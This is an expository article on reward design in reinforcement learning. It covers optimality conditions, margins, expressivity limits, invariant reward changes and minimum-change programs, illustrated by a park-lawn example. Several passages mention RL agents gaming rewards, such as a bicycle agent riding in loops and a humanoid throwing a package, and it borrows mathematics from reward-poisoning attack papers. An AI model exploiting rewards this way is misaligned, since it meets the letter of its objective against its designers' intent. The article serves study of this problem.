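# Designing rewards that make a target policy optimal and remain explicable

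## What the designer controls and what a good reward must do

Reward design means choosing the numerical reward for a learning agent so that the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour somebody wants. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent may be a robot controller or a game-playing program, and in some of the research it stands for a person, such as a student or a customer. The designer is whoever sets or changes the reward. The designer cannot pick the agent's actions and usually cannot change how the world responds to them, so they have to influence the agent's behaviour through the reward.

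The original reward exists before the designer changes anything, and it usually measures success at the task, for instance 1 when a parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. The designed reward is the one the agent receives after the designer's changes. An agent that optimises well will do whatever earns the most designed reward, including things the designer never thought of. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a common example, in which a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish can earn more by first making some.

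The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to use the reward only to state what they want done, and to put prior knowledge about how to do it into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Keeping such knowledge out of the reward is good advice when the original reward already favours the right behaviour and the agent can learn from it in a reasonable time, but often one of those conditions fails. Designers also can't set the initial policy or value estimates without access to the agent's internals, which a teacher doesn't have with a student.

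### States, actions and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A policy $\pi$ specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

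The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this keeps the total finite when the process can run forever and makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. A discount factor of 0.9 amounts to assuming that the process has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step.

In an example small enough to solve by hand, a walker stands at S, the corner of a park lawn, and can reach the far side either straight across the grass or by a path through W. The discount factor is 0.9.

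| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | lawn | 10 | the episode ends |
| S | path | 0 | the walker is at W |
| W | forward | 10 | the episode ends |
| W | back | 0 | the walker is at S |

An episode is one run from start to finish. By convention, the finish is a state that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0, so the same infinite sum applies whether or not the process ends.

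The state value of $s$ under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards if it follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ \pi\Big]$$

The action value is the same total when the agent takes some particular action $a$ first and follows the policy after that:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

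A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher state value in any state. In the park, going forward from W is worth 10. Taking the path from S is therefore worth $0 + 0.9\times 10 = 9$, while crossing the lawn is worth 10 immediately, so the walker crosses the lawn.

Suppose the designer is a park keeper who wants to protect the grass. The keeper's target policy is for the walker to choose path at S and forward at W, but this route is worth one point less than the other. The difference comes entirely from discounting. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes would be worth 10 and the walker would have no reason to prefer either. The original reward does not account for damage to the grass.

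The 9 also depends on what the walker does next, because an action has a value only given a policy for the actions that follow it. If the walker's policy were to turn back at W and then cross the lawn, taking the path would be worth only $0.9\times0.9\times10 = 8.1$.

Two further quantities describe a policy as a whole. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, build their analysis on both. Occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in a state:

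$$\mu^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The score is the expected discounted reward from the starting state (or averaged over the possible starting states), scaled by the same factor, and it equals the rewards weighted by occupancy:

$$\rho^{\pi,R} = \sum_{s}\mu^{\pi}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

A walker who starts at S and crosses the lawn has occupancy 0.1 at S and 0.9 in the finished state, for a score of $0.1\times10 = 1$. Under the target policy, the occupancies are 0.1 at S, 0.09 at W and 0.81 in the finished state, for a score of $0.09\times10 = 0.9$. These scores are the earlier values of 10 and 9 divided by ten.

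Unlike a policy's score, its action values can depend on what it prescribes in states it never visits. The lawn-crossing policy never visits W, so its score is 1 whatever it prescribes there, but the action value of the path is 9 or 8.1 depending on that prescription.

### Four demands on the reward

The wanted behaviour has to be optimal under the designed reward. The keeper could achieve this with a fine of 2 for crossing the lawn, which lowers the lawn's value to 8, below the path's 9. A bonus of 2 for stepping onto the path also works, because it raises the path's value to 11, above the lawn's 10. A bonus of 3 fails because the walker can collect it, turn back at W, and collect it again two steps later. Doing this forever is worth $3/(1-0.81)\approx 15.8$, more than the 12 from taking the bonus once and going forward. The larger bonus gets the walker off the grass but also stops the walker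 from ever arriving, so a stronger early reward can prevent the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

The keeper wants to reverse the walker's preference. Many other designers accept the original reward and only want the agent to learn from it faster. They need invariance, meaning that any policy optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original one.

The change to the reward should also be small, but researchers measure its size differently. Banihashem and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two rewards, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, use the discounted payments that the designer expects to make when the agent behaves as wished. By the first measure, a fine of 2 on the lawn and a bonus of 2 on the path are equally large changes. By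 the second, the bonus costs the designer 2 per walker, while the fine costs nothing because walkers who keep to the path never incur it. Under either measure, minimising the change makes the result fragile. A fine of exactly 1 leaves the lawn and path tied at 9, and a fine slightly above 1 leaves the path so narrowly ahead that an agent which optimises only roughly may still cross the grass.

A good reward must also give the learner feedback early. Optimality describes what an agent does once it has solved the problem completely, not how long that takes. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that delayed reward can slow learning exponentially in the length of the delay. Suppose the path had twenty steps, each with two actions to choose from, and every wrong choice sent the walker back to the start. A learner choosing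 at random would reach the end about once in a million attempts, and until then every reward on the path would be 0. The remedy is to put informative rewards along the way, but that means changing the reward in many places, which takes effort and makes the reward harder to read.

A person should be able to read the reward. An engineer has to check it to find out why a robot misbehaves, and a student has to understand what the points are for. Devidze and colleagues use sparseness, where only a few states carry a non-zero reward, as a proxy for ease of reading. The proxy is imperfect, because a robot's reward written as a short program with named terms may be non-zero almost everywhere and still make sense to an engineer. But when the reward is just a list of numbers, having fewer non-zero numbers makes it easier to check, though it also leaves the learner with longer stretches without feedback.

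Existing methods tend to lack at least one of these properties. Devidze compares six types of technique on invariance, ease of reading and informativeness (how far a reward speeds up learning by showing early which actions are good), and none has all three. A reward given only for completing the task is invariant and easy to read, but slow to learn from. Methods that seek the smallest change to the reward do well on invariance and ease of reading, but their effect on learning speed is an open question. Devidze does not compare the resources each method needs, so the full set of demands is harder to meet than the comparison suggests.

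Roboticists face the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods that write and revise rewards automatically, describes it as a choice between one extreme, where rewards are easy to optimise but match the designer's intent poorly, and another, where they match it well but are too sparse to learn from.

### Three kinds of designer

How much each demand matters depends on the designer's position.

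In robot training, the designer writes the whole reward, and the robot has no preferences of its own to work around. Changing a number in the code takes almost no effort, so there is little need to economize. The difficulty is getting the right behaviour from a system too complicated to solve by hand. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that should walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward code, produced a reward under which the humanoid threw the package. The package reached the target, so a measure that checked only for arrival would have counted the throw as a success. This is the same problem as in the lawn example, but here nobody can list all the shortcuts in advance.

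A designer who wants to influence people has to work with the reward they already have. Zhang and Parkes study an interested party who can add payments to an agent's own reward but cannot impose actions. Their examples include a teacher who gives gold stars and a firm that offers discounts to get a consumer to buy. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), published the same year, adds the example of a website that wants to encourage its users. Cost is central here because the payments come out of a limited budget. The payments in their model also cannot be negative, so a park keeper could not fine anyone and would have to make the path more attractive.

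Worse, the keeper may not know how much the walker values crossing the grass. With a bonus of 2, the path is worth 11 to the walker. That is enough if the walker values crossing the grass at 10, but a walker who values it at 12 will still cross.

Tutoring is the natural case for changing the reward while the agent is still learning. In one of Devidze's frameworks, the teacher watches the learner's current policy and redesigns the reward as that policy improves. The intended uses include educational games, training simulators and lessons in block-based programming. Early feedback matters most here, but the most useful feedback changes as the learner improves. A beginner may need points for placing the first correct block, but a week later the learner gains nothing from those points and might learn from a reward for getting a loop right. Because the reward keeps changing, a proof about the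 optimal policy under one fixed reward is no longer enough to determine what the learner will do.

These cases overlap. A designer can write a reward once for a human learner, or pay an agent whose habits are still forming. The exact mathematics mostly covers an agent that is easier to analyze than any of these, one that receives a complete description of the problem and works out a best or nearly best policy before it acts. Banihashem and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

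### Where the problem comes from

Researchers have adjusted rewards to help agents learn since the 1990s, when Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, treated the job as designing a richer reward function. This is usually called shaping, a term from behavioural psychology. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, applied it to an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly, much like the walker with a bonus of 3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to rewards that are not potential-based, meaning that they are not built from the discounted change in some function of the state. Policy teaching began in 2008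 with Zhang and Parkes's work on incentives, and Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, considered a designer with one specific policy in mind. Explicable reward design began in 2021, when Devidze and colleagues asked for rewards that are both informative and sparse.

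## Stating the target and testing whether a reward makes it optimal

A designer has to state a target before testing a reward against it, and the park keeper could do this in several ways. The keeper might want one exact policy, which takes the path at S and then goes forward at W, or accept any policy on a list, or only care that walkers keep off the lawn. The same bonus can succeed under one of these targets and fail under another.

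### What "made optimal" means

If the target is a single policy, the weakest requirement is that no other policy has a higher score, which still allows ties. A stricter requirement is that the target is the only optimal policy. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) goes further and requires the target's score to exceed that of every other policy by at least $\varepsilon$. The paper is about an attacker, but the mathematics is the same for a teacher.

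*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines two ways a reward can separate a set of acceptable policies from all others. In the equal version, all acceptable policies tie for the best score and every other policy scores strictly lower. In the range version, acceptable policies may have different scores, as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one.

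A designer who only wants to rule out certain actions can ask for less. Banihashem and colleagues require every policy whose score comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best to be admissible, meaning that it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. Some admissible policies may do badly, and the designer doesn't mind which of the good ones the agent picks. (This freedom has a price, because finding the smallest reward change that achieves it is computationally hard.)

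In the park, the effect of each definition comes down to a range of bonuses for stepping onto the path.

| What the keeper requires | Bonuses that achieve it |
|---|---|
| Path then forward is optimal, perhaps tied | 1 to 2.11 |
| Path then forward is the only optimal policy | between 1 and 2.11, ends excluded |
| Path then forward beats every other policy by at least 0.05 in score | 1.5 to 1.99 |
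| Path then forward and path then back tie for best, and both beat the lawn | exactly 19/9, about 2.11 |
| Path then forward and path then back both beat the lawn | above 1.9 |
| Every policy within 0.05 of the best score keeps off the lawn | above 1.5 |

The bonus of 3 that makes the walker circle meets the last two requirements. A keeper who wants walkers to arrive has to include arrival in the target, because testing the reward won't add that requirement. In this example, the equal version also holds only at a single number, so any rounding breaks it.

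### Why ties call for a margin

A bonus of exactly 1 leaves the lawn and the path tied, just as a fine of 1 does, and the designer cannot control how an agent breaks ties. Any bonus above 1 removes the tie, but there is no smallest such bonus: 1.1 works, and so do 1.01 and 1.001. If the target policy must instead be better by at least a fixed margin, a smallest sufficient bonus exists. Zhang and Parkes exclude ties this way by putting a small positive $\varepsilon$ into their constraints.

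The margin also helps with agents that optimise imperfectly. If the target scores at least $\varepsilon$ higher than every other policy, an agent that gets strictly within $\varepsilon$ of the best score must have found the target, because no other policy scores that high.

### The rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The paper addresses the reverse problem of inferring an agent's reward from its observed behaviour, but a designer can use the same description with the target policy in place of the observed one.

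Suppose first that the reward depends only on the state, so that it is a vector $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ in every state. In this notation, the state values are:

$$V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

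A policy is optimal in every state exactly when no single action has a higher action value than the one it prescribes. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a lecture derivation, the reward $R(s)$ appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels. This leaves $P_\pi V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$ in every state, and substituting for $V^\pi$ gives the Ng–Russell inequalities:

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a$$

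When the reward depends on the action as well, as it does in the park, it no longer cancels. Writing $R_\pi$ for the rewards of the policy's own actions and $R_a$ for the rewards of action $a$, the same steps lead to

$$(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi \;\ge\; R_a \quad\text{for every action } a$$

The matrices depend only on the environment, the discount factor and the target policy, all of which the designer knows. The optimality condition is linear in the unknown reward, so standard optimisation software can search the whole set of suitable rewards. Any positive multiple of a suitable reward is also suitable, as is any mixture of two suitable rewards, so the set is a convex cone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) restricts this cone to a polytope by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. A margin is meaningful only under some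 such convention, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every margin by ten.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest picking a reward that separates the observed policy from the others as much as possible, which amounts to maximising a margin.

The set also has a form that a designer can build from directly. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The discounted version is

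$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')V(s')-g(s,a)$$

Here the designer picks any number $V(s)$ for each state and an optimality gap $g(s,a)$ for each action in that state. The gap is the value the agent loses by taking that action once instead of following the target policy. It is zero for the target's own action and at least zero for the others. If the other gaps are all positive, the target is the only optimal policy.

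For the park, let $V(S)=10.5$ and $V(W)=10$, with a gap of 0.5 for the lawn and 0.55 for turning back. The formula gives rewards of $10.5-9=1.5$ for the path, $10.5-0.5=10$ for the lawn, 10 for going forward and $10-9.45-0.55=0$ for turning back. These are the original park's rewards with a bonus of 1.5 on the path.

### Checking one state at a time

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, to check whether the target policy outscores every other policy by a given margin, the designer only has to compare it with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|-|S|$ neighbours among the $|A|^{|S|}-1$ other policies. On a path of twenty steps with two actions at each, that means 20 comparisons instead of 1,048,575.

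Their proof starts from an identity that holds for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi'}=\sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\big]$$

Each term is the gap of the action that $\pi'$ takes, weighted by the share of time $\pi'$ spends in that state. Let $\pi\{s;a\}$ be the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise agrees with $\pi$. All the terms except one are then zero:

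$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi\{s;a\}}=\mu^{\pi\{s;a\}}(s)\,\big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

So the margin in score equals the gap in action value times the neighbour's occupancy of the changed state. The neighbour test and the Ng–Russell inequalities therefore compare the same pairs of actions on different scales.

If every neighbour scores at least $\varepsilon$ below the target, then every gap is positive and the target is the only optimal policy. Any policy that differs from the target in several states is therefore worse than the target, so switching to the target's action in at least one of those states raises its score. Repeating such switches until only one difference remains produces a neighbour that scores at least as high as the original policy. This neighbour scores at least $\varepsilon$ below the target, so the original policy does too. The bound therefore holds for every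 alternative to the target.

### The test in the park

With a bonus of 1.5, the target policy is worth 10.5 from S and 10 from W. At S, taking the lawn instead of the path is worth 10, which is 0.5 less. At W, turning back instead of going forward is worth $0.9\times10.5=9.45$, which is 0.55 less. Both deviations are worse, so the bonus makes the target policy optimal.

The two margins differ much more when measured in score. A walker who crosses the lawn has an occupancy of 0.1 at S, because the episode then ends, so the margin is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. A walker who takes the path and always turns back spends about 47% of the discounted time at W, so the margin there is about $0.47\times0.55=0.26$. A designer who sets a margin in score therefore requires a wide gap in action value where the agent never returns to the state after the wrong action, and a much narrower gap where it can repeat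 its mistake.

The test also detects the circling that a bonus of 3 causes. The target passes at S, 12 against 10, but fails at W, where turning back is worth $0.9\times12=10.8$ and going forward is worth 10. In general, a bonus of $b$ produces a gap of $b-1$ at S and $1.9-0.9b$ at W, so raising $b$ strengthens the preference for the path but weakens the preference for finishing the walk. The gap at W reaches zero at $b=1.9/0.9$, or about 2.11. At that bonus, circling and arriving are both worth about 11.1 from S.

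The two gaps are equal, at about 0.53, when the bonus is about 1.53. No bonus on the path alone can guarantee a larger margin in action value. With a fine on the lawn, the margin at S has no such limit, because the fine leaves the value of the target policy unchanged and gives the walker nothing to collect by turning back.

The neighbour test assumes that the environment is ergodic, which for Rakhsha and colleagues means that every policy has positive occupancy in every state. The park violates this assumption, since a walker who crosses the lawn never visits W. The checks above still hold because both neighbours of the keeper's target visit the state in which they differ from it, but the violation matters for other targets. For example, with the bonus still at 1.5, the policy of crossing the lawn at S and turning back at W scores 1. Changing only the action at W leaves the score at 1, and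 changing only the action at S makes the walker circle, which scores about 0.79. Neither neighbour does better, yet changing both actions gives the keeper's target, which scores 1.05.

Checking action values in every state, including unvisited ones, avoids this mistake. At W, going forward has a value of 10 and turning back has a value of 9. Letting some episodes begin at W also works, because every policy then visits it.

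### What no reward can express

Whether any reward makes a given target policy optimal depends partly on what the reward is allowed to take into account. Zhang and Parkes give an example with two states and two actions, stay and move, in which the target is to stay in both states. If the reward depends only on the state, staying is strictly better than moving only in the state with the higher value, so it cannot be strictly better in both. The designer can at best make staying and moving equally good in both states.

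Rewards that also depend on the action remove the problem. As Zhang and Parkes note, the designer can pay the same positive amount for every action that matches the target and nothing for the rest. This makes any single policy uniquely optimal in every state. However, it may be expensive, or impossible if the designer can't observe actions.

A set of policies is harder to target than a single policy. Abel and colleagues use the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. They prove that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends on the present state and action but not on the history, makes exactly these four policies optimal. If always left and always up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal actions in every square. A policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is then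 also optimal, even though it is not one of the four.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) turns this reasoning into an exact condition. A set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if it contains exactly the policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. A rule that links the choice in one state to the choice in another fails this condition. So does a requirement to randomize, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is too.

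The range version can be satisfied for more sets of acceptable policies than the equal version. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the only unacceptable policy is to take the second action in both. No reward satisfies the equal version, because any reward that makes the other three policies optimal also makes this one optimal. For the range version, Abel and colleagues give the second action a lower reward than the first in each state.

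These limits don't matter if any acceptable policy will do, because the designer can pick one and make it strictly optimal. They apply when the agent must remain free to choose, for instance when walkers may keep to the left or to the right but must be consistent. The designer can then add the walker's earlier choice to the state and reward repeating it.

Abel and colleagues also count a single policy as inexpressible if it differs from another only in a state the agent never reaches. This is a weaker objection to rewards because the two policies produce the same outcomes, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between their outcomes.

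For a finite environment and a list of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either constructs a reward or establishes that none exists:

1. Compute how often, with discounting, each acceptable policy visits each state.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value from the start, and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least $\varepsilon$.
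4. Find the reward that makes $\varepsilon$ as large as possible, keeping the rewards within fixed bounds. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, return that reward. Otherwise, report that there is none.

The fringe serves the same purpose as the neighbours in the single-policy test. All the constraints are linear, so the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But that size includes the length of the list, and a target such as "keep off the lawn" can cover exponentially many policies. The polynomial running time also depends on letting rewards take any value. If the designer has to choose them from a fixed set of numbers, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most researchers expect none exists.

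Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 randomly drawn sets of policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, so failures also occur outside contrived examples. The range version succeeded more often than the equal version, and success became less common as the acceptable policies differed more.

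Abel and colleagues also designed a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Under the two acceptable policies, the agent is extremely cautious. Next to the fire, it chooses a sideways move and relies on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, an agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values by trial and error, quickly settled on one of these policies. Under the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned slightly different behaviour. The designed reward already contained a great deal of knowledge about the answer, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge, so the speed of learning is not a fair measure of how fast an agent could learn from a reward written without it.

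### Changes that leave the optimal policies alone

A designer who has found one suitable reward has found many. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which changes preserve the full set of optimal policies. A new reward $R'$ does so if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

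$$R'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\Psi(s')\;\le\;\Psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all others. This is the building formula again. $\Psi$ takes the place of the state values, and the difference between the two sides is the optimality gap. The designer can choose one number freely for each state and any positive gap for each action that was not optimal.

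Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is one such change. Another is the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, which leaves every gap unchanged. The designer can also widen or narrow the gaps, as long as none reaches zero. When the reward depends on the state the agent lands in, the designer can change the rewards for individual landing states while keeping their average the same, because only that average affects the action's value. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution.

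Skalse and colleagues require more than invariance. Invariance allows the designed reward to break ties, so if two policies are optimal under the original reward, the designed reward can make only one of them optimal, even though this changes the set of optimal policies.

The freedom lets a designer move reward to an earlier point. Starting from the park with a bonus of 1.5, the keeper could change the rewards to 10.5 for stepping onto the path, 0 for going forward at W, and −10 for turning back, while leaving the lawn at 10. At S, the path is then worth 10.5 and the lawn 10. At W, going forward is worth 0 and turning back is worth $-10+0.9\times10.5=-0.55$. The gaps are still 0.5 and 0.55, but the walker receives the whole reward one step sooner. The reward for stepping onto the path is far above the limit of 2.11 and is safe only because of the penalty for turning back.

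Of these changes, scaling and potential-based shaping preserve the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, according to Skalse and colleagues, while redistribution and changes to the gaps may work only in the environment for which the designer worked them out. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for targets. Their algorithm can search for one reward that works in several environments, but sometimes no such reward exists even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

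The discount factor matters too, even for shaping, because the added terms cancel only if the designer and the agent use the same one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the right policy may no longer be optimal under a reward inferred from behaviour if the discount factor changes even slightly. The park's bonus of 1.5 makes the target optimal only for discount factors between 0.85 and about 0.93. The walker crosses the lawn at 0.8 and circles at 0.95.

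## Finding the smallest reward change that makes one policy optimal

Many rewards make the keeper's target optimal, and most of them have little to do with the original reward. With the building formula, for instance, the keeper could make up a value for each state and ignore the 10 points walkers get for reaching the far side. A designer who trusts most of the original reward, or who must justify every change to it, will look for the reward closest to it that makes the target optimal. Most of the mathematics comes from papers on reward poisoning, in which the designer is an attacker.

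### The minimum-change program

Let $R$ be the original reward, $\hat R$ the designed reward and $\pi_\dagger$ the target policy. The designer solves

$$\min_{\hat R}\ \lVert \hat R-R\rVert_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho^{\pi_\dagger,\hat R}\ \ge\ \rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\},\hat R}+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a\ne\pi_\dagger(s)$$

The constraints apply the neighbour test, but require the target policy's score to exceed each neighbour's by a margin. The number $p$ determines how distance is measured. With $p=1$, the distance is the sum of the absolute changes; with $p=2$, it is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance; and with $p=\infty$, it is the largest absolute change.

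A margin in action value works too, and Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use one. Their agent learns from a fixed batch of recorded experience. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the records and then plans, while the designer edits the recorded rewards beforehand. The program treats the action values as extra unknowns:

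$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,Q(s',\pi_\dagger(s')),\qquad Q(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\varepsilon$$

The equation for optimal action values normally contains a maximum over the next action, which makes it nonlinear. Here the second constraint guarantees that the target policy's action attains the maximum, so the equation can use that action's value instead and stay linear.

A solution always exists because we can use a version of Zhang and Parkes's scheme, which gives the same reward for every action that matches the target policy. Ma and colleagues set the reward to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for the target policy's actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for all others, so their action values are $\varepsilon$ and 0, respectively.

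Both programs are convex because their objectives are convex and their constraints, like the Ng–Russell inequalities, are linear in the unknown rewards. Any local minimum a solver finds is therefore a global minimum. The constraints are linear because the transitions are fixed, which lets the designer compute every occupancy in advance.

If the designer can also change the transitions, the occupancies become unknown and the constraints contain products of unknowns. Suppose the keeper plants a hedge, so that a walker who tries to cross the lawn succeeds with probability $q$ and receives reward $g$ for succeeding. The path is worth 9, so a margin of 0.5 in action value requires $qg\le 8.5$. The keeper can choose $q=1$ and $g=8.5$, or $q=0.5$ and $g=17$. But halfway between them, at $q=0.75$ and $g=12.75$, the lawn is worth about 9.56 and the walker prefers it to the path. A solver working in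 small steps can therefore get stuck at a design that requires a much larger change than necessary.

Rakhsha and colleagues timed the computation on a chain of states. Computing a change to the rewards alone took 0.01 seconds with four states and 0.61 seconds with a hundred. Computing a joint change to rewards and transitions took 8 and 273 seconds for the same chains, using a heuristic that may miss the smallest change. The extra computation can be worthwhile, because the joint change was sometimes much smaller in their experiments. Changing only the transitions may not work. If every action earns the same reward in every state, changing where the actions lead gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another. In the four-state chain, no change to the transitions alone could produce a score margin above about 0.75.

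### The lawn, solved three ways

The keeper's target is path at S and forward at W, with a margin of 0.5 in action value. Let $d_L$, $d_P$, $d_F$ and $d_B$ be the changes to the rewards for lawn, path, forward and back. The reward in the finished state stays at 0. At S, the path has to beat the lawn:

$$d_P+0.9\,(10+d_F)\ \ge\ 10+d_L+0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_P+0.9\,d_F-d_L\ \ge\ 1.5$$

The 1.5 consists of the lawn's original lead of 1 and the margin of 0.5. At W, going forward has to beat turning back:

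$$0.19\,d_F-0.9\,d_P-d_B\ \ge\ -1.4$$

With no changes, the left side of the second constraint is 0, so the constraint already holds with slack. It also holds for all the designs below, so the keeper's problem is to bring the left side of the first constraint to 1.5 with the smallest reward change.

| What the keeper minimises | Lawn | Path | Forward | Least cost | Gap at W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
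| Total change, using a fine | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.90 |
| Total change, using a bonus | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| Euclidean change | −0.534 | +0.534 | +0.480 | 0.895 | 1.51 |
| Largest single change | −0.517 | +0.517 | +0.517 | 0.517 | 1.53 |

Subtracting a point from the lawn's reward or adding one to the path's gains a full point in the first constraint. Adding a point to the reward for going forward gains only 0.9, because the walker receives it a step later. The smallest total change therefore leaves the forward reward unchanged and either subtracts 1.5 from the lawn's reward, adds 1.5 to the path's, or splits the 1.5 between them. These are equally good solutions to the program, but the keeper should prefer the fine on the lawn, because the bonus on the path nearly uses up the gap at W and the fine doesn't affect it.

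The Euclidean measure squares each change, so one large change adds more to it than several small ones with the same total. The design that minimizes this measure changes each entry in proportion to the effect of a unit change in that entry, so the three changes are 1, 1 and 0.9 times $1.5/(1^2+1^2+0.9^2)=0.534$. If the measure counts only the largest change, the other entries can change by up to the same amount without increasing it, and all three entries move by $1.5/2.9=0.517$.

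Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the least Euclidean change always has this kind of structure. Let $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$\hat R-R=\sum_{(s,a)}\alpha_{s,a}\,\big(\psi^{\pi_\dagger}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0$$

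where the sum covers only the neighbours that the target beats by exactly the margin. Rewards go up where the target spends more time than those neighbours and down where it spends less. In the park the only such neighbour is the one that crosses the lawn, and the differences are 0.1 for the path, 0.09 for forward and −0.1 for the lawn, the same proportions as in the table.

There is also a difference of −0.09 in the finished state, because a walker who crosses the lawn finishes sooner and spends more time in that state. If the keeper let the program change that state's reward too, the smallest Euclidean change would fall to about 0.79. The program would then subtract about 0.37 from every walker's reward at each step after arrival, forever, which solves the mathematical problem but isn't a sensible way to run a park.

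Ma and colleagues saw the same effect in a grid world. The agent had to get from a start square to a goal, with a reward of −10 for each grey square and −1 for each white one. Its best route went around the grey squares, but the target policy took a shorter route through two of them. With a margin of 0.1 in action value, the smallest Euclidean change was about 2.64, spread over many rewards, with an increase of 2.139 at the goal. The smallest total change was a single edit that added 3.27 to the reward for choosing "up" at the goal, where the agent stays forever once it arrives. The agent can collect this reward repeatedly, so reaching the goal sooner outweighs the two penalties on the way.

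That edit would have no effect if the episode really ended on arrival. Before solving the program, a designer should therefore fix the value of every reward that has to keep its meaning. These equality constraints keep the program convex, but they can increase the size of the smallest reward change or leave the program with no solution.

### Which measure of cost to use

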